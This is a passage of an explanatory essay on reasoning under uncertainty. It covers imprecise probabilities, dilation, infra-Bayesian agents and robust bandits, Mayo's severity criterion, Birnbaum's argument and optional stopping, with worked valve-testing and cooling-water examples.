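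Unless we assume that the buying and selling prices are equal, the betting argument leads to sets of probability functions, with a single function as a special case. We can also infer less from prices about a set than about a single function. For example, a set containing only 0.3 and 0.4 gives the same prices for these bets as one that also contains every value in between.

### What a set can express

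In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) share Shafer's objection to additivity. They say a common way to get a credal set in machine learning is to train several predictors and keep all their predictions. If three networks give a valve a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of being faulty, the lower probability of a fault is 0.1 and the upper probability is 0.4. Averaging the predictions would hide the disagreement.

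A credal set can also leave open how two events are related. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) lists this use among the motives for the theory. If we know nothing about whether two pressure tests miss the same valves, a faulty valve's chance of passing both could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and 10% exceeds the factory's limit.

Credal sets can also explain choices that a single probability cannot. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". If they have a single probability for each colour, the first choice means they think red is more probable than blue, and the second means the opposite. With a credal set, red has probability 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to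 2/3, so someone who dislikes unknown odds can make both choices.

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein reject this explanation. They think people are applying a rule of thumb suited to ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it. A reasoner with a single probability function could share that suspicion.

The accuracy argument is harder to adapt to credal sets. Take a coin of unknown bias, whose probability of heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under squared error, giving heads a probability of 1/2 has an error of 0.25 however the coin lands. If the whole range had an error below 0.25 however the coin landed, a reasoner would do better with the range even for a coin known to be fair. If its error were above 0.25, she would do better with 1/2 even for the unknown coin. At exactly 0.25, the range and 1/2 are equally accurate.

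Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no score expressed as a single number can be strictly proper for credal sets. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler have proposed a weaker standard that such a score can meet. Credal sets still lack a satisfactory measure of success, which weakens the case for them. But it doesn't follow that the evidence about the unknown coin supports 1/2 over every other number.

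### Ten trials without a failure

A credal set can begin with no commitment and still learn from frequencies. In Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, the system acts as if it had already seen s extra trials but didn't know what share of them failed. After k failures in n real trials, the probability that the next one fails lies between these limits:

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

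With s = 2, testing valves of a new design gives these results:

| Trials | Failures | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

A reasoner who starts by treating every long-run failure rate as equally plausible would put the probability of failure at 1/12 after ten trials without a failure. That is in the middle of the model's range. The range also shows how much the answer could change with a different starting assumption. The factory would need 1,998 trials without a failure to bring the upper probability down to one in a thousand. As trials accumulate, the width of the range shrinks towards zero, and a single probability becomes a good summary.

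The choice of s still matters when there are few trials. With s = 1, the upper probability after ten trials without a failure is 1/11 instead of 1/6, so using the model still requires judgment.

We also can't avoid that judgment by putting every possible starting probability into the set. Suppose a valve passes the pressure test three times, and the test errors are independent. A starting probability of 0.99 that the valve is faulty falls to about 0.10. But a starting probability of 0.999999 falls only to about 0.999, and there are always more extreme values. A set that begins with the whole range from 0 to 1 therefore still covers the whole range after the tests.

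Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Walley replies that total ignorance is a poor starting point for practical problems, and that starting close to it can give reasonable results. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of credal sets avoids the problem. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids it by fixing s, which limits how much data any opinion in its set can outweigh.

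### When the set doesn't settle the choice

After ten trials without a failure, the factory has to decide whether to install the next valve of the new design. As before, installing a faulty valve costs 100 and scrapping a sound one costs 1. If the probability of a fault is 0, installing has an expected cost of 0 and scrapping costs 1. If it is 1/6, installing has an expected cost of about 16.7 and scrapping about 0.83. Minimizing expected cost therefore means installing the valve under some functions in the credal set and scrapping it under others.

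Several rules cover this situation. Under the worst-case rule, the system compares 16.7 with 1 and scraps the valve. It would keep scrapping until about 200 trials in a row had succeeded, while a reasoner who started with all failure rates equally plausible would begin installing after 100. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one probability function in the set, so it permits both installing and scrapping. That may describe the evidence faithfully, but the system still needs some other way to choose.

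The worst-case rule has more trouble with sequences of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately turns down both, because each has a worst-case expected loss of 10.

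Elga first argued that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers then pointed to a rule that does, and he acknowledged it in an erratum, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule has counterintuitive consequences elsewhere. A system could also evaluate its plans as a whole and recognize that accepting both bets guarantees a gain. The betting argument's original worry doesn't apply here, since a system that passes up a certain gain doesn't lose anything it already had.

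### A fair coin and an unknown one

New evidence can make a credal set less definite. Suppose you toss a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias without looking at either, and a friend tells you only whether they matched.

Let x be the unknown coin's probability of heads. The coins both land heads with probability x/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − x)/2, so they match with probability 1/2 whatever x is. If your friend says that they matched, then

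$$P(\text{fair coin landed heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{x/2}{1/2} = x$$

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the fair coin landed heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range. If your friend says they didn't match, this probability is 1 − x, which also covers the whole range. This spreading is called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White thinks this case shows that something is wrong with credal sets. You know nothing about the second coin, so hearing that it matched the first seems to give you no information about the first. You also know in advance that your probability will spread whatever your friend says, which seems a good reason to spread it now.

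Defenders reply that a match is irrelevant only if x is 1/2. If the second coin were certain to land heads, a match would prove that the fair coin had landed heads too. The two answers also leave you in different states, although the range for heads is the same, because a higher x makes heads more probable after "match" and less probable after "no match".

That makes dilation understandable, but dilation can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers you, for 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin lands heads. Before your friend speaks, the bet has an expected gain of 0.1. Afterwards, the worst case is an expected loss of 0.4, so under the worst-case rule you refuse the bet. If you foresee this, you would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer. For a reasoner with a single probability function, free information never makes a decision worse on average.

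Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider changing the rule for updating credal sets and excluding the sets that cause dilation as possible remedies. One kind of modified rule discards functions that assigned the evidence a very low probability. That could help with belief inertia, but not with the coins, because every function in the set gave a match a probability of 1/2. According to *ambiguity coherence and performance*, another proposed rule, Alpha Cut, avoids some of the main criticisms but has its own problems with ambiguity, coherence and performance.

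### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning and decision that combines sets of hypotheses with the worst-case rule. Its main motivation is that a Bayesian learner's strongest guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is true, which is unlikely when the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner.

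Infra-Bayesianism also changes how an agent updates after an observation. Each member of an infra-Bayesian set has a probability function and an extra number, which records the value the agent's plan would have had in the cases the observation ruled out. In the two-coin example, accepting the bet whatever the friend says has an expected gain of 0.1 for every x. The agent still takes the bet after hearing "match" because the extra number makes it count both halves of that plan.

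In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They tested it mostly on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. When they gave it a single set of ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

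In the next problem, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, even in ways designed to trick the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 a round. It can still earn up to 0.3 a round less, on average, than the better arm would have paid. For a Bayesian agent that picks the first arm, this shortfall can reach 0.5.

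Aryal and colleagues chose Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case. They acknowledge that an agent spreading its probability evenly over the allowed cases would also pick the second arm.

The hardest test adds a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and prepares for the worse case. Both learn about the arms in the ordinary way. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that always chooses the arm with the highest expected reward.

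| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian with the right starting probability. It does far better than a Bayesian that is badly wrong about the danger. In mostly safe worlds, though, its median regret is about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian.

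However, the Bayesian doesn't need to be very accurate to avoid the trap. The published figures imply that the trap springs about once in a hundred pulls, which reduces the average reward in a risky world by about 10 per pull. If a is the probability that the world is risky, the better arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10a per pull, and the other arm has 0.3. A Bayesian agent that had worked out which arm was better would avoid that arm if it thought the world was more than 4% likely to be risky. A cautious starting probability would have prevented most of the damage in this test without a credal set.

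Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. The agent chose the most profitable strategy at every level of the predictor's accuracy. But it knew the accuracy and all the payoffs, so this tested its decision rule, not how it represents ignorance. They describe their work as a proof of concept, limited to small sets of hypotheses and to problems in which one choice doesn't affect the next.

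### The computational cost of preparing for the worst

Larger problems need an algorithm that can find the worst case quickly. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study when this is possible. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and the learner knows the possible hypotheses but not which is true. The learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any probability function from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the outcome is drawn from that function.

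Kosoy and Pathak use a weaker definition of regret. They compare the learner with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do, and so chooses the arm with the highest guaranteed average reward. The learner can have zero regret by this measure even if another arm would have earned more.

They found an efficient algorithm for one class of problems. Suppose the arms are settings of a machine and the outcomes are measurements of its output. The possible settings must form a ball (a disc in two dimensions, a solid sphere in three), and so must the possible measurements. Linear equations link the settings to the average measurements but may leave some of those averages for the adversary to choose. The reward must also be linear, and a further condition excludes cases in which the solutions of the equations only just touch the ball.

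The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and picks the arm whose worst outcome in or near that region is best. If the results fall well outside the region, it enlarges the region and chooses again. Over T rounds, its total regret grows roughly in proportion to √T. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Kosoy and Pathak's first bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, which would be 10,000 over a million rounds. They credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the improvement.

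This class includes an ordinary bandit problem with linear rewards, for which regret must already grow at least as fast as √T. Using credal sets instead of single probabilities therefore doesn't make regret grow much faster here. The computing time also remains polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Small changes to the problem remove that advantage. If the measurements form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A simplex is the natural shape for the shares of valves that are sound, cracked and leaking. The problem is also hard if the settings form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations contain certain products of three variables.

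In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where that step is easy but learning the hypothesis is computationally hard.

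## Why do error statisticians say that evidence is not a probability?

The arguments from Cox's requirements, from betting and from accuracy are all about degrees of belief. An error statistician can accept them all and still hold that evidence for a claim is not a degree of belief in it. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that a new valve design has no flaw. She may be that sure because her tests would have exposed a flaw, or because she was nearly that sure before she ran them. The 95% is the same in both cases, but she has learned much about the design only in the first.

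### Three jobs for probability

Deborah Mayo developed this view over several decades, partly with the economist Aris Spanos and partly with the statistician David Cox (not the Cox of Cox's theorem). A review of her book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three uses of probability that she distinguishes. Suppose we want to know whether the new valve design cracks in the cold, and the prototypes have survived some time in a cold chamber.

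Probabilism uses probability to grade the claim itself, by how probable it now is that the design is sound. The performance view uses it to grade the procedure, by how often people who test designs this way will reach a wrong verdict in the long run. Mayo's own view, which she calls probativism, uses it to grade how well this test probed this claim, by how likely the cold chamber was to expose the flaw if the design had it.

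In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo calls good long-run performance necessary but not sufficient. To see why it might not be sufficient, suppose a laboratory has twenty cold chambers, one of which has a broken thermostat and never gets below room temperature. The other nineteen expose every flawed design. If technicians choose a chamber at random, the laboratory misses only 5% of flawed designs in the long run. But if your prototypes went into the broken chamber, their survival is no evidence that they can withstand cold.

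### What makes a test severe

Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, explain the idea with a man called George, who weighs himself before and after a trip to Paris. He uses several well-calibrated scales, all of which register the difference when he picks up a potato weighing a tenth of a pound. None of them shows any change after the trip, so we can infer that George has gained no more than some small amount.

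One justification for inferring that George gained no weight is that people who reason this way are rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos think that's true but beside the point, since we want to know about George, not a long series of travellers. They also reject the idea that a low error rate "rubs off" on the single case, giving the inference about George a low probability of being wrong. They believe the scales because at least one would have shown a gain if George had gained weight. It would be a preposterous coincidence if scales that weigh every known object correctly went wrong only for an object of unknown weight.

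They turn this into a definition. A claim H passes a severe test with data x if:

1. x accords with H.
2. The test would very probably have produced a result that accords less well with H, if H were false.

The first condition requires the data to be more probable if H is true than if it is false. The severity is the probability in the second condition. Severity is a property of a particular combination of test, result and claim, so it makes no sense to call a test severe without saying which claim it probed. High severity is not the only thing worth having, because a claim that is true by definition passes with maximum severity, but nobody learns anything from it.

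### The cooling water

Mayo gives the example of a body of water, which we can take to be the cooling water from a power station. Engineers want to know whether its true mean temperature exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 readings, which scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The standard deviation of the average, called the standard error, is therefore 10/√100 = 1 degree. Their average is 152 degrees.

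To find the severity of "the true mean exceeds 150", we suppose that the claim is false and that the true mean is exactly 150, the false case hardest to tell from a true one. An average of 152 would then be two standard errors too high, and about 98% of samples would give a lower average, which would fit the claim less well. If the true mean were below 150, the percentage would be higher. So the severity is about 0.98.

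The same calculation works for any other threshold $\mu_1$:

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = P(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = \mu_1) = \Phi(152 - \mu_1)$$

Here $\mu$ is the true mean, $\bar{X}$ is the average of the readings, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard errors above its centre. The claim that the mean exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for 152 and 0.16 for 153. The readings are therefore good evidence that the water is a little too warm, but poor evidence that it is three degrees too warm.

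This protects against the common mistake of inferring a large difference because a very sensitive test has detected some difference. If the engineers took 10,000 readings, the standard error would be 0.1, and an average of 150.2 would again be two standard errors above 150. "Exceeds 150" would still have a severity of 0.98, but "exceeds 151" would have practically none. Mayo and Spanos compare this to fishing with a net fine enough to hold one-inch guppies, where a catch is no reason to expect a nine-inch fish.

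Two philosophers of science, Noah van Dongen and Jan Sprenger, and the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers object that severity does not depend on what is normal. The claim "exceeds 153" has a severity of 0.16 whether the water is usually at 150 degrees or at 100, and they think the usual temperature should matter. Mayo replies that an average about fifty standard errors above the expected value would make her suspect the thermometer. She adds that ruling out 100 degrees does not rule out the other temperatures below 153. The critics are right that the severity stays the same, but Mayo's second point explains why it should.

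### The same numbers from Bayes' theorem

A Bayesian can reproduce all of these severities by starting with a flat prior, which treats all values of the true mean as equally plausible. After the readings, her beliefs about the true mean form a bell curve centred on 152 with a standard deviation of 1, and 98% of that curve lies above 150.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity | Probability, flat prior | Probability, prior centred on 150 |
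|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Exceeds 151 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Exceeds 152 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Exceeds 153 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

The last column gives the probabilities for a Bayesian who expected the water to be near 150, with a standard deviation of 1. Her probabilities are lower because she gives her expectation as much weight as the readings. Her expectation does not affect the severities, which describe what the test could detect.

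In *Two Severities?* (2014), an exchange on Mayo's blog, the statistician Corey Yanofsky points out that this agreement makes it hard to choose between the two theories. Error statisticians credit the good answers to severity and Bayesians credit them to Bayes' theorem, and in simple problems you can't tell from the numbers who is right.

In this example, severity follows the negation rule. Mayo and Spanos note that in a one-sided test like this one, the severities of "exceeds 151" and "does not exceed 151" add up to 1. So if severity is not a probability, we need a different example to show it.

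### An item that passes inspection

The following example is not Mayo's. An item passes an inspection whose only possible results are pass and fail. If the inspection is thorough, 99% of faulty items fail, compared with only 5% if it is lax. In both cases, 1% of sound items fail.

Sound items pass 99% of the time, while faulty ones pass 1% of the time under the thorough inspection and 95% under the lax one, so a pass accords with the claim "this item is sound" under either inspection. The severity is the probability that the item would have failed if it were faulty, which is 0.99 for the thorough inspection and 0.05 for the lax one.

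The claim "this item is faulty" fails the first condition. A pass is less probable for a faulty item than for a sound one, so the result doesn't accord with the claim. The claim also fails the second condition. No result could accord with it less well than a pass does, so the probability of a worse result is 0.

| Inspection that the item passed | Severity of "sound" | Severity of "faulty" | Probability of "sound", if 2% of items are faulty |
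|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.99 | 0 | 99.98% |
| Lax | 0.05 | 0 | 98.1% |

Under Cox's negation rule, the grade of "faulty" would have to determine the grade of "sound". But when "faulty" has grade 0, "sound" has grade 0.99 in one row and 0.05 in the other, so no function can give the second grade from the first, even if the grades are rescaled. The grades in Shafer's theory of belief functions break the rule in the same way.

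In the water example, the severities of "exceeds 151" and "does not exceed 151" must add up to 1 because the two claims meet at a boundary. We calculate both severities by supposing that the true mean is exactly 151, so they are the two parts of a single bell curve. "Sound" and "faulty" don't share a boundary. We calculate the severity of "sound" by supposing that the item is faulty, and the severity of "faulty" by supposing that it is sound. These are rates for two different groups of items, so they don't have to add up to 1 or any other fixed total.

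The second row is the important one for Mayo. In her exchange with Yanofsky, she insists that low severity is not evidence that a claim is false, since it may only mean that the test was poor. She adds that we may know a claim to be true even though a given test hardly probed it. After the lax inspection, it's reasonable to be 98% sure that the item is sound, but almost all of that confidence comes from the factory's records.

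A Bayesian can express this too, by noting that the item had a 98% chance of being sound before the inspection and that the lax inspection raised it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. She can also divide the probability that a sound item passes by the probability that a faulty one does. The ratio is 99 for the thorough inspection and about 1.04 for the lax one. So the example shows that severity does not behave like the probability of a claim, but evidence might still be a *change* in probability.

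### Adding a claim that nobody tested

Mayo has a separate argument against measuring evidence by changes in probability. Suppose that astronomers measure how far the sun bends starlight, and the result agrees with Einstein's general theory of relativity (H). Let J be the unrelated claim that the water at Fukushima is safe.

Suppose H (relativity is true) and J (the water is safe) are independent and each starts with a probability of 0.5, so "H and J" starts at 0.25. Suppose also that the starlight result has a probability of 0.9 if relativity is true and 0.1 if it is false. Bayes' theorem then raises H to 0.9 and leaves J at 0.5, so "H and J" rises to 0.45. If evidence for a claim is whatever raises its probability, the starlight result is evidence that relativity is true and the water is safe. It is also evidence that relativity is true and the water is *not* safe, since the probability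 of that claim also rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

Mayo gives the combined claim minimal severity because unsafe water would make it false, yet the astronomers would still have measured the same starlight.

Yanofsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it is a problem. The starlight makes the combined claim more plausible, but not plausible enough to act on, and a Bayesian who reports all the numbers will also report that J's probability hasn't changed. That seems right, since nobody who read the full report would drink the water because of it. But it also means that a rise in a claim's probability doesn't show that the data tested the whole claim. To find out which part they tested, we have to look at the parts separately, as severity requires.

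### A valid theorem about something else

If this is right, Cox's theorem can be valid and still be about the wrong quantity. It governs how credible a statement is, while error statisticians want to measure how well it has been tested. In the same exchange, Yanofsky defends his Bayesian approach by appealing to Cox, whose requirements he considers a sensible extension of classical logic. Mayo does not dispute the mathematics. She answers that probabilities may serve to measure belief in a hypothesis, but that this is "very different from measuring how well tested" it is.

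Cox's plausibilities are always relative to information the reasoner takes as given. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, objects to any theory that calculates a degree of support from a hypothesis and a statement of the evidence. She quotes the Bayesians Colin Howson and Peter Urbach as saying that how you came to accept the evidence is irrelevant to their theory. For Mayo, this is often the main question, because two sets of data may fit a hypothesis equally well, but one may come from a procedure that would have produced a good fit whether or not the hypothesis was true.

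Cox's theorem allows a reasoner to include how the data were produced in its information. For example, it can reason from the statement "The item passed a lax inspection", which led to sensible probabilities above. Cases are harder when the experimenter chose when to stop collecting data, or chose the hypothesis after seeing the data.

Giving up Cox's rules also has a drawback: severity has no general rule for combining claims with "and". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Mayo wants to build up support for large theories by testing small claims one at a time, but uncertainty accumulates with each added claim. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.6. Mayo calls this the drag-down effect. She replies that an overall conclusion can sometimes "lift off" and be more reliable than its parts, because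 independent tests agree on it.

The review gives an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking of how that might happen. Biologists see the same structure in a cell with an optical microscope and an electron microscope. The two instruments work on different physical principles, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same illusion. The example is convincing, but the reviewer complains that Mayo doesn't say when to expect lift-off and when to expect drag-down. A scientist can judge this case by case, but a machine that has to combine thousands of test results needs a rule, and the conjunction rule provides one.

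### A rare disease

The best-known objection to severity is that it leaves out base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. Howson and the philosopher Peter Achinstein have both raised it. Suppose you test positive for a disease that affects 0.1% of people. The test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people.

If you test positive, the claim "you have the disease" seems to have passed a fairly severe test. The result accords with the claim, and if the claim were false, you would have had a 95% chance of testing negative, so its severity is 0.95. But the probability that you are ill is about 2%, because false alarms outnumber true ones, as they did for the valves. In every 100,000 people, 100 ill people and 4,995 healthy ones test positive.

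Mayo and Spanos reply to a version of this argument about scientific hypotheses. Critics imagine drawing a hypothesis at random from an urn in which, say, half the hypotheses are true, and conclude that the one drawn has a probability of 0.5. Mayo and Spanos call this a fallacy because the 0.5 describes the process of drawing from the urn, while the particular hypothesis drawn is either true or false. They also ask which urn we should use. A hypothesis about a drug could belong with all medical hypotheses, with those about similar drugs, or with those from the same laboratory, and each urn would give a different probability. We would also hardly ever know what share of the hypotheses in any urn were true, since we can only count how many have survived testing so far.

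This reply is strong for a theory of gravity, because there is no population of universes to sample. It is weaker for the disease, because people with and without it can be counted, and the 2% is an ordinary frequency. Mayo allows for this by distinguishing screening from inference. In screening, she accepts prior probabilities that come from real frequencies, so she can agree that only 2% of people who test positive are ill. But she denies that this percentage measures how well the test probed the claim about you.

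According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the statistician Richard Royall separated the question of what to believe about a hypothesis from the question of what the data show about it compared with an alternative. The positive result raises your probability of being ill about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, so a Bayesian can say both that the result is fairly strong evidence of illness and that you are probably healthy.

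An error statistician has more trouble saying both things, because she holds that a severely tested claim is warranted. A doctor who told everyone with a positive result that the evidence warranted a diagnosis would be wrong for 98% of them. The error statistician could answer that a severity of 0.95 isn't enough, and Mayo and Spanos say that a single significant result is at most *some* evidence. If you had three positive results, with independent errors, the severity would be 0.9999 and the probability that you were ill would be 89%. But if the disease affected one person in a million, that probability would be less than 1% after the same three results. How much severity is enough depends on how rare the disease is, so the doctor needs the base rate.

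### Acting on a severe test

A doctor also has to decide whether to treat you. Suppose treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm and leaving an ill person untreated does 10. Treatment then does less harm on average if the probability of illness exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Your probability is 2%, so the doctor should not treat you based on this test alone. She would treat you if she mistook the severity of 0.95 for the probability that you were ill.

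After explaining the cooling-water result, Mayo remarks that what to do about it is a distinct question. That's a fair division of labour, but it leaves the second question without an answer. Error rates can take us part of the way. Instead of asking how probable it is that you are ill, we can compare rules for treating people, and work out the average harm that each rule does to healthy people and to ill ones:

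| Rule | Harm per healthy person | Harm per ill person | Average harm if 0.1% are ill | Average harm if 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Treat those who test positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Treat everybody | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

Treating everybody is never better than treating those who test positive, so we can rule it out without knowing how common the disease is. The choice between the other two rules depends on the base rate. Treating nobody does less harm on average if fewer than about 0.5% of people are ill. Otherwise, treating those who test positive does less harm.

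An error statistician can accept the missing number for the disease because it is a frequency. No such frequency exists for the new valve design, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to sell the valves. He can supply a prior, as a Bayesian would, or use the worst-case rule, which needs none. Under that rule, if a flaw would do more harm than holding the valves back, he would not sell them even after they passed a test that would have exposed the flaw 99% of the time. To sell them, he would also need some way to treat the flaw as ruled out.

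## Does consistent updating protect a reasoner from being misled?

A reasoner that follows Cox's rules uses Bayes' theorem to update its probabilities as evidence arrives. This keeps its new probabilities consistent with its old ones, but doesn't tell us how often it will become confident of something false. It could be misled if an experimenter chooses when to stop collecting data, or if it never considered the true hypothesis.

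### Two engineers with the same results

Suppose half the valves of an old design crack in a cold chamber. Two engineers, Anna and Ben, each test whether a new design cracks less often. Anna decides to test 12 valves, and 3 of them crack. Ben decides to keep testing until 3 valves have cracked, which happens at the twelfth valve.

Let p be the new design's cracking rate. There are 220 ways to place 3 cracks among 12 valves, so Anna's result has probability 220p³(1 − p)⁹. Ben's last valve had to crack, which leaves 55 ways to place the other two cracks, so his result has probability 55p³(1 − p)⁹. The 220 and the 55 cancel when we compare two values of p, so each result is 4.8 times as probable if p is 1/4 as if p is 1/2.

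According to the likelihood principle, the evidence that data provide within a model depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. By this principle, Anna and Ben have the same evidence, and their reasons for stopping are irrelevant.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) shows that Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. If the decision to stop depends only on the data, then the data determine whether the experiment stops, whichever hypothesis is true. The stopping rule therefore multiplies the probability of the data by 1 under every hypothesis and leaves the posterior unchanged. This requires a prior that doesn't depend on the experimenter's plan, and Hendriksen and colleagues point out that some standard priors do.

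Error statisticians disagree. They calculate the p-value, which is how often a result at least this extreme would occur if the hypothesis under test (the null hypothesis) were true. If the new design were no better than the old one, Anna would see 3 or fewer cracks 7.3% of the time, while Ben would need 12 or more valves 3.3% of the time. At the usual 5% level, Ben rejects the null hypothesis and Anna doesn't.

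### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that two principles most frequentists accept commit them to the likelihood principle. Under the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if the difference between them is uninformative about the hypotheses. Under the conditionality principle, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the result carries the same evidence as it would have if someone had chosen the experiment that was run.

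Suppose a fair coin toss had determined whether Anna's plan or Ben's was used, and we know that the experiment ended with 3 cracks in 12 valves but not which plan was used. The probability that it was Anna's is 220/275, or 4/5, whatever p is. Learning which plan was used would therefore give us no more information about p, so by sufficiency the two results provide the same evidence about p in this coin-toss experiment. By conditionality, each result also provides the same evidence as it would without the coin toss. Anna's real result and Ben's must then provide the same evidence about p.

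Mayo (2013), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that the two steps use different error rates. In the coin-toss experiment, a frequentist who doesn't distinguish the two plans averages their p-values and gets 5.3%. Mayo takes conditionality as requiring us to drop this average once we know the plan, and to use 7.3% for Anna or 3.3% for Ben. But the results were equivalent only under the average.

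The statistician Philip Dawid thinks Mayo has changed Birnbaum's conditionality principle. In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), he says that Birnbaum's principle is an equivalence and doesn't tell anyone to replace one calculation with another. Mayo's instruction to do so comes from a different principle, due to David Cox. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle doesn't follow from Cox's version, but says this doesn't affect Birnbaum's theorem.

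Dawid seems right about the theorem. But a frequentist can accept Cox's version and reject Birnbaum's, because Birnbaum's equivalence would make 5.3% mean the same as both 7.3% and 3.3%. Dawid concedes that rejecting a premise is logically sound, though he finds it ad hoc. Birnbaum himself later rejected the likelihood principle because it gave no control over how often people misinterpret evidence.

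A Bayesian doesn't need the theorem. Another *Discussion* of Mayo's paper (2014) notes that a form of the likelihood principle follows from conditional probability alone for Bayesians with proper priors.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Anna and Ben both stopped for innocent reasons. Now suppose the cooling water's true mean temperature is exactly 150 degrees, but some engineers want to show that it isn't. They take readings in equal batches. After each batch they test all the readings so far at the 5% level, and they stop if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from 150.

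| Maximum number of tests | Chance of wrongly rejecting 150 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

These figures follow from the bell curve. The chance of a false rejection rises by less than five percentage points with each additional test because the tests share most of their data. But it keeps rising, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false rejection is certain, as *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out. Error statisticians do test repeatedly, but they adjust the threshold for rejection. With five tests, requiring 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 brings the overall error rate back to 5%.

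A Bayesian with a flat prior can be misled in the same way. Her 95% interval for the mean extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the sample average, so it excludes 150 exactly when the ordinary test rejects 150. If the engineers keep sampling, the interval is certain to exclude the true mean eventually, though this may take a very long time. She has applied Bayes' theorem correctly throughout, and her own rules don't allow her to adjust the interval for the engineers' stopping rule.

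The flat prior isn't strictly a probability function, because equal weights on an endless line can't add up to 1, but the engineers could do the same thing if she used a very wide bell curve instead. She could then reply that her intervals contain the true mean 95% of the time under any stopping rule, provided that true means vary as her prior describes. But that 95% is an average over a prior that assigns zero probability to the single value 150, so it gives no protection when the mean is exactly 150.

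### A limit on false alarms

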